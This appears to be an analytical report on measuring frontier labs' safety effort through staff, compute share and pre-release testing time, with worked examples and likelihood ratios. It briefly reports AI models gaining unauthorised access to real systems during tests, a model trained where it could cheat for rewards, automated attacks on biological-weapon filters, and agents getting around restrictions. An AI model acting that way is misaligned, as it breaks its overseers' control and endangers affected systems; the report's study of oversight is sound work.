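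| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category is also one of the most useful commercially. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, and Delaney and colleagues note that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. A lab that cared only about sales would still have produced some of those 31 papers. Work in the last few rows has less commercial value, so an increase there would be better evidence of reinvestment.

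This survey is now an old baseline. Delaney and colleagues expected research on deliberately misaligned models to grow slowly without outside help, but Anthropic has since done some of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then watching it attack simulated computer systems. Labs also keep some safety research private for good reasons, such as to avoid teaching attackers how to defeat a safeguard, so publication counts are incomplete.

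### Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers

A lab can also increase its safety staff by reassigning existing employees. In the same statement, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

Some of the press made the reassignment look like a response to those incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company "is reallocating resources toward model security", and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also described it in the present tense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, correctly dated its start to April. Anthropic says the reassignment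 was temporary and that each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. By its account, most teams had met them by early summer, so the reassignment was largely over when the public first heard of it.

The engineers seem unlikely to have just kept their old jobs under new titles. Anthropic says that its product teams stopped developing most new features, and it lists results such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. However, it doesn't say how many of the 150 went to each area. Some may have spent the spring preventing service failures, which is the kind of product quality that customers already pay for.

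Repair seems the better description. Anthropic's security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running more AI agents than the existing monitoring could handle. The engineers were closing a gap that Anthropic's growth had created. Even a complacent lab would have closed some of it, because the theft of a model would be a commercial disaster.

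Reinvestment better explains what Anthropic gave up. Besides halting most new features, it moved some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security. OpenAI's best released model was well ahead of Anthropic's that spring, though Anthropic may have been ahead with unreleased models. The move was also unlikely to be for show, since the company gave the figure of 150 only months later. By August it had a reputation to repair, which may have influenced what it chose to publicise then.

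This delayed some other safety work. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for speeding up the general hardening of its systems. It thought the hardening would improve safety more than the research would, which may be true. But an observer who adds the new arrivals to the safety count without subtracting the postponed work will overstate the increase.

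This is best described as early repair with some reinvestment. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable, since either kind of lab would protect its models but a complacent one would be less willing to stop product work. That would raise an observer's confidence in reinvestment from 50 to 67 per cent. The evidence is weaker than the headline number suggests, because almost all of it comes from Anthropic and because the hardening missed an important area. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

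The episode also shows that a single headcount can badly misrepresent a lab. The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic a month before the move began. Someone who added them in May would have more than doubled the total, then had to remove most of them by autumn. If all 150 stayed for three months, they did about as much work as 38 permanent staff would in a year. A crawl of LinkedIn would probably have missed the move, because few people update their profiles for a temporary assignment.

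### Headcount when agents do the work

Headcount measures safety effort less well when software does much of the work. In August 2026, according to Financial Express, Anthropic's AI agents worked about six hours for every hour its employees worked, and 19 hours for every human hour in its research organisations. Citing the company's share prospectus, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits as well as coding.

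Safety's share of a lab's work can fall even when its headcount holds steady. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, so 9 per cent of its researchers work on safety. Each capability researcher directs 19 hours of agent work for every hour of their own, but each safety researcher has only enough computing power for nine. Counting human and agent hours equally, safety gets 1,000 units of work and capabilities get 20,000, so safety's share of the work is just under 5 per cent. An hour of agent work is not worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, but the example shows why evaluators need figures for computing power as well as headcount.

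Automation can also reduce the number of people without reducing safety. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people in its bug bounties at getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic ran this test on its own filters, so the results deserve some caution. Glass.ai counted bug-bounty participants as safety staff, so a lab that replaced them with a better automated system would look worse on Glass.ai's measure.

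People still matter where someone has to make a decision. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and problems began to arise faster than the company could fix them. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system, and it found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments.

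Having more alignment researchers would not necessarily have helped if none of them reviewed flags. A better indicator of review capacity would be the number of qualified reviewers per 100 flagged cases, together with the age of the oldest unresolved case. An assessor could also check a sample of dismissed flags to see whether reviewers were keeping up by working carelessly. A lab could meet a headcount target by hiring almost anyone, but it would struggle to fake all of these measures at once.

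### What a change in the safety share would show

A rising share of safety staff is weak evidence that a lab is reinvesting, provided the definition of safety staff has stayed the same. The share may also rise because the lab hired people to comply with a new law or cut its sales staff. The lab could also have given its product testers new titles, which takes little effort. To rule out retitling, an assessor could ask what the additional people did before, what they do now and which of their tasks the lab would drop if customers could not notice. The assessor should also count departures, since a lab can announce 50 new safety jobs while losing 50 experienced researchers.

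A lab can hire many safety staff without raising their share of headcount. Rai reports that Anthropic's total headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that it had reached about 5,300. If the safety share stayed constant, safety staff also grew more than fivefold, or about two and a half times a year. That would be too little if hazard grew sevenfold a year, as task length may be doing, unless automation made up the difference.

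A fall in the share of staff who work on safety is ambiguous. The number of safety staff may be growing while the sales force grows faster, or AI agents may have taken over routine tests. The evidence of complacency is much stronger if the number of people doing safety work without commercial value falls, nobody can point to automated systems that do this work instead, and the lab's models are becoming more dangerous.

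Recruiting and training a researcher usually takes longer than a lead lasts, so permanent headcount is better for judging a lab over several years. Temporary transfers like Anthropic's happen quickly enough to show what a lab does with a particular lead, but outsiders may not hear of them until the engineers have returned to their old jobs.

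## The share of computing power spent on safety

Safety researchers can do little without computing power, or compute, and the same is true of the AI agents that now do much of the work in research teams. A lab buys or rents specialised chips and divides their compute among research, training and customers. An observer who knows this split can learn what the lab's managers prioritise. Safety's share is the compute that goes to safety work divided by a stated total.

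### Why compute is a telling budget line

Labs seldom have as much compute as they could use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a company filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", shared by customers, in-house users and the teams that research and build models. Anthropic adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A chip that runs a safety experiment could therefore have served a paying customer or helped to train a stronger model. This makes compute a more costly signal than a job title. A lab can give its product testers safety titles for free, but if it gives a tenth of its chips to safety researchers, it loses what those chips would have earned elsewhere.

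Compute is also easier to measure than most kinds of effort. Labs count it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". What a chip was doing is harder to establish than how long it ran, and some research is both safety and capability research. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research.

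Other safety work uses hardly any compute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has warned that safety research usually doesn't need nearly as much compute as frontier training, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall safety effort. A reviewer who spends a week reading suspicious training environments may prevent a serious accident while using almost no compute. A low share is therefore normal even at a careful lab. Changes at one lab over time, or differences between labs that use the same definitions, are more informative than a single lab's share at one time.

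### What the share is a share of

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute one year and 300 the next, while safety's share falls from 10 to 6 per cent. Safety compute still grows, from 10 units to 18:

growth in safety compute = growth in total compute × new share ÷ old share = 3 × 6 ÷ 10 = 1.8

The lab cut safety's share of its compute by two-fifths, from 10 per cent to 6, but its total compute tripled, so safety compute nearly doubled, from 10 units to 18. A critic could accurately cite the cut and the lab the increase. Safety researchers would have ended up with less compute than they started with only if their share had fallen below 3.3 per cent. Compute for everything else grew faster, from 90 units to 282, or 3.1 times. As with the invented lab Alder, whether this lab's safety work has kept up depends on how fast the hazard from its models grew.

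The share also depends on what counts as total compute. If the total includes the chips that serve customers, safety's share falls whenever a product sells well, even if the researchers carry on as before. A share of research compute avoids this problem, but it can rise simply because a lab cuts its other research. Suppose a lab uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety, and the other 40 for customers. Safety gets 10 per cent of research compute and 6 per cent of all compute. If a new product then sells well and managers move 20 units from capability research to customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 15 per cent, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before. The lab has slowed its capability research, which may make the world safer, but it did so to earn more revenue.

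Research compute is usually the better denominator for judging complacency, because capability research creates much of the hazard that safety research is supposed to reduce. The lab should also publish the total amount, so that readers can spot a rise like the one in this example.

A third option is to measure safety compute against the compute a lab had secured by a certain date. That total stays fixed while the lab grows, so a promise that sounds large can soon become a small share of the lab's compute.

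Lawmakers face similar problems when they write rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, aimed at making the rules harder to game, giving consistent results across companies and countries, and avoiding discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk. For example, if a rule capped a lab's research compute and counted safety experiments towards the cap, the lab would have a reason to run fewer of them.

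### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge did not cover compute secured after July 2023, and OpenAI did not say how much it would provide each year.

The team did not know either, according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and its total then doubled every year.

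| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute in use | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the casual reading, safety researchers would get 15 times as much compute as under either of the last two. Under those two, they would get 20 of the 1,500 units the company used over the four years, or 1.3 per cent.

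About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. If these accounts are right, OpenAI was not giving the team a fifth of the 2023 amount every year. It may still have been on course to keep the pledge on one of the weaker readings, since the team lasted less than a year and the pledge's four years run until 2027.

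Others have since attributed a figure of 1 to 2 per cent to an April 2026 New Yorker article. That figure can be compared directly with the 20 per cent only if both are shares of the same total. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 2 per cent of the new total would be 4 per cent of the old one, which is close to the reading of 5 per cent a year.

In a 2024 letter to American senators, OpenAI wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". On this reading, a shortage of chips in one team does not show that OpenAI broke its word. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general. Work to stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers would count under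 the letter, but hardly under the announcement. In the letter, OpenAI also changed "four years" to "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

Observers could therefore learn very little from the pledge, because a complacent lab could have made it almost as easily as a careful one. It looked like a tied-hands signal, which harms the sender only if the sender breaks its word, but outsiders could not show a breach before 2027 and perhaps not even then.

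The refused requests are better evidence because they show how managers responded when a safety team asked for more computing power. Every lab short of chips refuses some requests, but routinely refusing a team that already has far less than the share it expected seems perhaps three times as likely at a complacent lab as at a reinvesting one. Most of the testimony is anonymous, though Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute".

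To make a similar pledge credible, a lab could, for example, promise to use at least 10 per cent of its research GPU-hours each quarter for safety projects on a published list, and have an outside auditor check. Observers would then know within months whether the lab had kept its promise.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. The figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. About 6 per cent of the compute for AI research went to safety, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

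Press accounts conflict over what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Reuters reports that 12 per cent of the compute used for research that AI carried out itself went to safety. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, agrees. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* states more loosely that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, which fits the same reading. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published more than a month later, reports that AI-driven research used 12 per cent of all research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. The Reuters reading is probably correct, since the accounts from the days after the announcement support it and only the later one does not.

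If so, safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-led research than of its other research. Suppose AI led a quarter of the research, measured by compute. With safety at 12 per cent of that quarter and 6 per cent overall, its share of the remaining three-quarters would be 4 per cent. Safety researchers may have handed more of their work to agents than their colleagues have, perhaps because agents can attack a safeguard repeatedly with little supervision. If Anthropic's overall safety share rose next year, an observer would want to know whether the company had changed its priorities or had just automated its safety tests first.

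The 6 per cent is also a share of research compute only. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of the company's spending on compute went to something other than serving paying customers. If research took 70 per cent of all compute, safety research took about 4 per cent of the total. Journalists could accurately report 4, 6 or 12 per cent for the same week, provided they labelled the figure correctly.

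A single week may be unusual. If a lab normally uses 1,000 units of research compute a week, including 60 for safety, its safety share is 6 per cent. If a training run that uses 400 of those units ends and its chips stand idle for a week, the share that week is 10 per cent. A lab that chooses which week to publish could pick a flattering one. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this, since 6 per cent is unlikely to impress the public. The company also intends to publish the measures regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company, which would make it harder to pick a flattering week in future.

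Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The 6 per cent figure is much lower. It covers only computing power, while budgets also pay for salaries, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A comparison with rivals would be better evidence about complacency, and Anthropic published its methods partly so that other labs could produce comparable figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect such figures confidentially and publish only industry totals. This would make labs less reluctant to disclose them, but an industry total cannot show whether the leader is spending a smaller share of its computing power on safety.

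Outsiders can already estimate some of the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research and for running models. The estimates include compute on rented chips, because some labs rent most of theirs. If Epoch AI found that a lab's compute had tripled and the lab's published safety share had fallen from 10 to 6 per cent, a reader could work out that safety compute had risen to about 1.8 times its earlier level, provided both figures covered the same activities. Without the lab's own figure, a reader could not tell from the total how much went to safety.

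Anthropic's decision to publish the figure is stronger evidence of how it treats safety than the figure itself. A complacent lab would be less willing to publish a figure as low as 6 per cent and commit to updating it. But the announcement came days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, when silence about Anthropic's own research would have been awkward. For the decision to publish, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of reinvestment over complacency seems reasonable. The 6 per cent figure adds almost nothing until it can be compared with a later one or a rival's.

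### How a lab could prove its figure

Anthropic's figure would be more useful if every lab calculated its own the same way and someone checked the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a four-step method for this. The method is meant to verify that labs have slowed their capability research, but the same accounting would also give a figure for safety.

The lab begins by logging every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, the log also includes the owner, the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn. An auditor needs this record because an agent working for a safety team could launch capability experiments of its own, which would be counted as safety work if the log showed only the team's name. For customer jobs, the log includes the account, the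 model, the amount of text processed and whether the lab later trains on the results. Each monitoring job is linked to the job it monitors.

Next, the lab converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Without this step, a lab could overstate safety's share by giving its safety researchers older chips. If those researchers got 10 of 100 chips, and each of the other 90 did three times as much work, safety's share would be 10 per cent of the chips but only 3.6 per cent of the compute.

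AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than the rule Anthropic described, which covered work that served both aims equally, so the same lab would probably report a lower safety share under their method. They admit that the boundary has many edge cases but think its exact position matters little, as long as a lab cannot use compute from outside the capability category to make large capability gains. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare chips or new equipment not yet in use.

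Dean and Larsen give an example of the result for a lab that has not slowed down.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers and training on the results | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

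Non-capability research gets 4 per cent of all compute and 6 per cent of research compute (4 out of 68), which happens to match Anthropic's figure. If the lab counts safeguard classifiers as safety work, safety gets 8 per cent of all compute. If it also adds the classifiers to the research total, safety's share of that total is 11 per cent (8 out of 72). A lab with accurate logs could advertise any of these figures.

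The classifiers are the most doubtful item. They check customers' requests, so the compute they use grows with sales, and a lab has commercial reasons to run them anyway. Non-capability research is also not quite the same as safety research. It could include a study of how people use chatbots, and it excludes any safety technique that also makes a model more useful. To detect reinvestment, an observer would need the lab to break this category down further.

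In the third step, the lab publishes its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, drawn so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. If 10 per cent of the compute labelled non-capability went to capability work, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent was mislabelled, the chance falls to 45 per cent, though it rises as reports accumulate. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the lab's own description of it.

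Dean and Larsen want labs to publish these reports where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that labs publish under SB 53, a California law, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They accept that executives might still lie, or might not know what their staff were hiding. But a chief executive who is liable for a number has a strong reason to make sure it is true, so the requirement might lead labs to check themselves much more carefully.

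Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under great pressure to cheat during one. They think an audit with additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then.

That is accurate enough for their purpose. In their example of a slowdown, capability work falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20, and an error of six percentage points could not hide such a large change. It may not be accurate enough for measuring safety's share of compute. If the audit could be wrong by six points of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported 4 per cent for non-capability research might have done none. If the error is instead 6 per cent of each reported figure, the true value would lie between about 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, which is more than precise enough. Using the method to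 detect complacency would therefore require the second kind of accuracy.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two problems, either of which can arise without anyone lying. One is that a lab's accounts can leave out compute used on its behalf. Suppose a lab uses 100 units for research, including 6 for safety, and a partner company takes over 30 units of the capability work on its own chips. The lab's safety share rises from 6 to 8.6 per cent, although the total amount of capability research hasn't changed. Outside estimates like Epoch AI's offer a partial check, since an auditor could ask about any large gap between the compute a lab seems to use and the compute in its accounts. These estimates would not help if outsiders attributed the missing chips to the partner.

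The other problem is that a lab can classify capability work as something else. The safety share is so small that the same lab could double it, from 6 to 12 per cent, by reclassifying 6 of its 94 units of capability work as safety. Researchers who train a model to find flaws in computer code might sincerely call this safety work, although the model would probably also become a better programmer. Goodhart's law suggests that more researchers would label such work as safety if a regulator set a minimum share. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs state in each report that they are doing neither of these things. A lab that was doing either would then be making a false statement, for which it could be held responsible.

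### Who gives up the compute

A lab that wants to spend more compute on safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. In his paper, Gan tries to work out which is better. In the model, a regulator decides how one lab divides its compute during a "takeoff period", in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

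The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The probability of this happening in a given month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the lab's best model, and pace is how fast *F* is rising. The first term, *h*, is the monthly risk of having a model that capable. The second, *k*, is the risk of each further step in capability, however long the step takes. *S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard from then on, so knowledge gained early protects the lab for longer.

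How quickly *S* grows depends on *s*, the percentage of all compute that goes to safety research. Compared with a lab at the starting share of 5 per cent, learning is faster by a factor of

½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5)

Doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up a lab's learning about safety by only about a fifth. Half of that learning comes from studying models the lab has already released, which uses none of the safety compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

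If the additional compute for safety comes from customers, capability advances on the same dates as before, but customers get worse service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. For example, halving capability research's share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The lab then has more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it is exposed to the risks of each level for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research is no longer necessary. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without taking more than a fixed amount of service from customers or delaying any level of capability by more than a year.

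Whether safety compute should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much of the released compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, they benefit from finishing early, and taking compute from them removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service they lose, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If they can use none of it, delay does them little harm, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, so some compute should come from there too. In Gan's main scenario, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5 per cent after the takeoff period.

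The best plan that takes compute only from customers cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as consequences of that group's judgments, not as estimates. Capability research becomes a better source of compute than customers if it starts with more than 64 per cent of the lab's compute. Since Anthropic uses at least 73 per cent of its compute budget for something other than paying customers, Gan concludes that capability research would be the better source there. That conclusion is a little hasty, because some of the 73 per cent may go to uses other than capability research, such as the staff's own use of Claude.

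Gan's model also implies that a falling share slows safety learning even when the amount of safety compute grows, because learning in the formula depends on the share and not on the amount. If the lab whose compute tripled while its safety share fell from 10 to 6 per cent is modelled with 10 per cent as the starting share, its safety learning would slow by 11 per cent. If learning depended on the amount instead, with the same diminishing returns, it would speed up by 17 per cent.

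Whether the share or the amount of compute is the better guide probably depends on the kind of work. Experiments on the newest model take more compute as models grow, so a safety team needs more compute just to run the same number of them. The share is the better guide for this work. Checking a fixed set of old models does not take more compute as new models grow, so the amount matters more for that work. A lab that defends a falling share by pointing to the growing amount should therefore be able to show that its safety researchers can run more experiments on its newest models than they could a year ago.

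A falling share can even be part of a good plan. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator sets the ratio of safety compute to customer compute highest early on, because early knowledge reduces all the later hazard, and then lets it fall. A lab could use this to excuse a decline, but only credibly if its safety share was high to begin with. A drop from 15 per cent to 10 might fit such a plan, but a drop from 6 to 4 would not, because the lab never made the large early investment.

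The source of the compute also matters for a reason specific to a leading lab. Suppose Gan's lab raises safety's share of all compute from 5 to 15 per cent. If the 10 points come from serving customers, the lab loses revenue but keeps its lead, because its capability research continues as before. If they come from capability research, rivals can catch up. The lab is reinvesting its lead in safety only in the second case. Safety's share of all compute is the same in both cases, and its share of research compute is similar, at 23 per cent in the first and 27 per cent in the second. To tell the cases apart, an observer needs to know capability research's share of all compute, which stays at 50 per cent in the first and falls to 40 per cent in the second.

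A complacent lab would be unlikely to make either sacrifice on this scale. If an auditor confirmed that a leader had moved 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, and no law or recent accident explained the move, a likelihood ratio of 5 or more would be reasonable. An unaudited rise of one or two points should get a ratio close to 1, since a lab could produce it by relabelling a few projects or choosing a quiet week for the measurement.

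## Time allowed for testing before release

Safety staff and computing power do little good if a lab releases a model before anyone has finished testing it. The testing window runs from when testers receive a near-final model until the lab releases it or starts using it widely in-house. At the usual pace of progress, four more weeks of testing shrink a lab's lead on Epoch AI's index by about one point, and some leads are smaller than that.

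### Where the window starts and ends

Labs often give testers a checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through its training. A lab can count testing time from the day testers receive the checkpoint or from the day they receive the final version. It can stop counting when the public gets the model, when selected customers do, or when its own staff start using it widely.

Suppose a lab called Hazel gives testers an early checkpoint on 1 March and the final version on 22 March. Its staff start using the model widely on 29 March, selected customers get it on 12 April, and everyone else gets it on 26 April.

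| Days of testing, counted from | To wide internal use | To selected customers | To public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 28 | 42 | 56 |
| Final version | 7 | 21 | 35 |

Hazel can truthfully claim 56 days of testing, although its testers had the finished model for only a week before the whole company was using it. When to stop counting depends on the risk. Criminals can't misuse a model until they can reach it, so public release is a sensible end point for tests of misuse. But an agent that gets around its restrictions can do damage as soon as staff put it to work, so for that risk the count should end when wide internal use begins. The count should usually start with the final version, because late training can change a model's abilities and behavior.

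The testing window for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be measured to either of two release dates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company released the model first to a small group of trusted partners, on 26 June, at the American government's request. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026) dates the public release to 9 July. Using the later date makes the testing window 13 days longer.

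It also matters whether testers get the model before or after the lab adds its safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do with a stolen model, while tests with them show whether the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely tested both versions and that outside evaluators mainly tested the one with safeguards. OpenAI has since provided both in at least one case, giving METR (2026) the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. If a lab finishes its safeguards three days before release, testers have only three days to attack them, even if they have studied the underlying model for much longer.

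### The record since GPT-4

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time allowed for testing its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises that report, gives the testing time as six months for GPT-4 and just days for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless". According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and the short windows applied to both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a personal summary of the same article, adds that testers often worked on earlier versions of the models.

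When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models and guarding against severe risks. But a framework can require a test without giving testers enough time to do it well. OpenAI released its first models under the new version, o3 and o4-mini, that same month. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both below the "High" threshold in all three of the framework's risk categories.

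METR also tested the two models. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it said its evaluation took "a relatively short time" and that it expected higher scores with more effort. Short tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers who run out of time are more likely to miss a capability than to credit the model with one it lacks.

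METR has given exact figures for two other OpenAI models. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release and had access to GPT-5 for four weeks. The public record for other models has gaps. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports by date but doesn't give the length of each testing window, and the list includes no report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later flagship. The table leaves out tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and windows that labs may state in their own system cards.

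| Date | Model | Testers | Window before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's safety evaluators | About six months | City AM, from the Financial Times |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| April 2025 (date of report) | Recent OpenAI models | Staff and outside groups | Days | City AM, from the Financial Times |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | "Relatively short", with no number of days | TechCrunch |
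| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | None stated | METR |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Not in METR's list, which gives only the report's date | METR |

Governments publish even less about testing time. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but that count doesn't show how long the center had for any of them.

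Competition explains much of the fall in testing time from six months to days. GPT-4 kept first place on Epoch AI's index for almost a year, whereas Google DeepMind had just taken the lead from OpenAI when the Financial Times report appeared on 11 April 2025. That suggests competitive pressure more than complacency. However, METR got only one week with GPT-4.5 in February, when OpenAI still led.

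OpenAI was also ahead when it gave METR four weeks to test GPT-5, so its lead can't explain why METR's testing time quadrupled. New European rules might explain the increase, because they mention a period of almost exactly four weeks.

### Whether any rule sets a minimum

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the American executive order of June 2026 sets a minimum number of days for testing. The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (European Commission, 2025). Companies that sign it promise to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A signatory could therefore defend a shorter period for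 a simple, familiar test, and a new kind of test might need a longer one.

Signatories must also give independent external evaluators adequate time. They don't have to use such evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The 20 days include time spent designing the test, so some of those days could pass before the final version of the model exists.

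The code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. It also calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations earlier, at suitable points such as when more people get access. These don't have to meet the same standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A lab could therefore give a new model to its whole staff before testers have had their 20 days.

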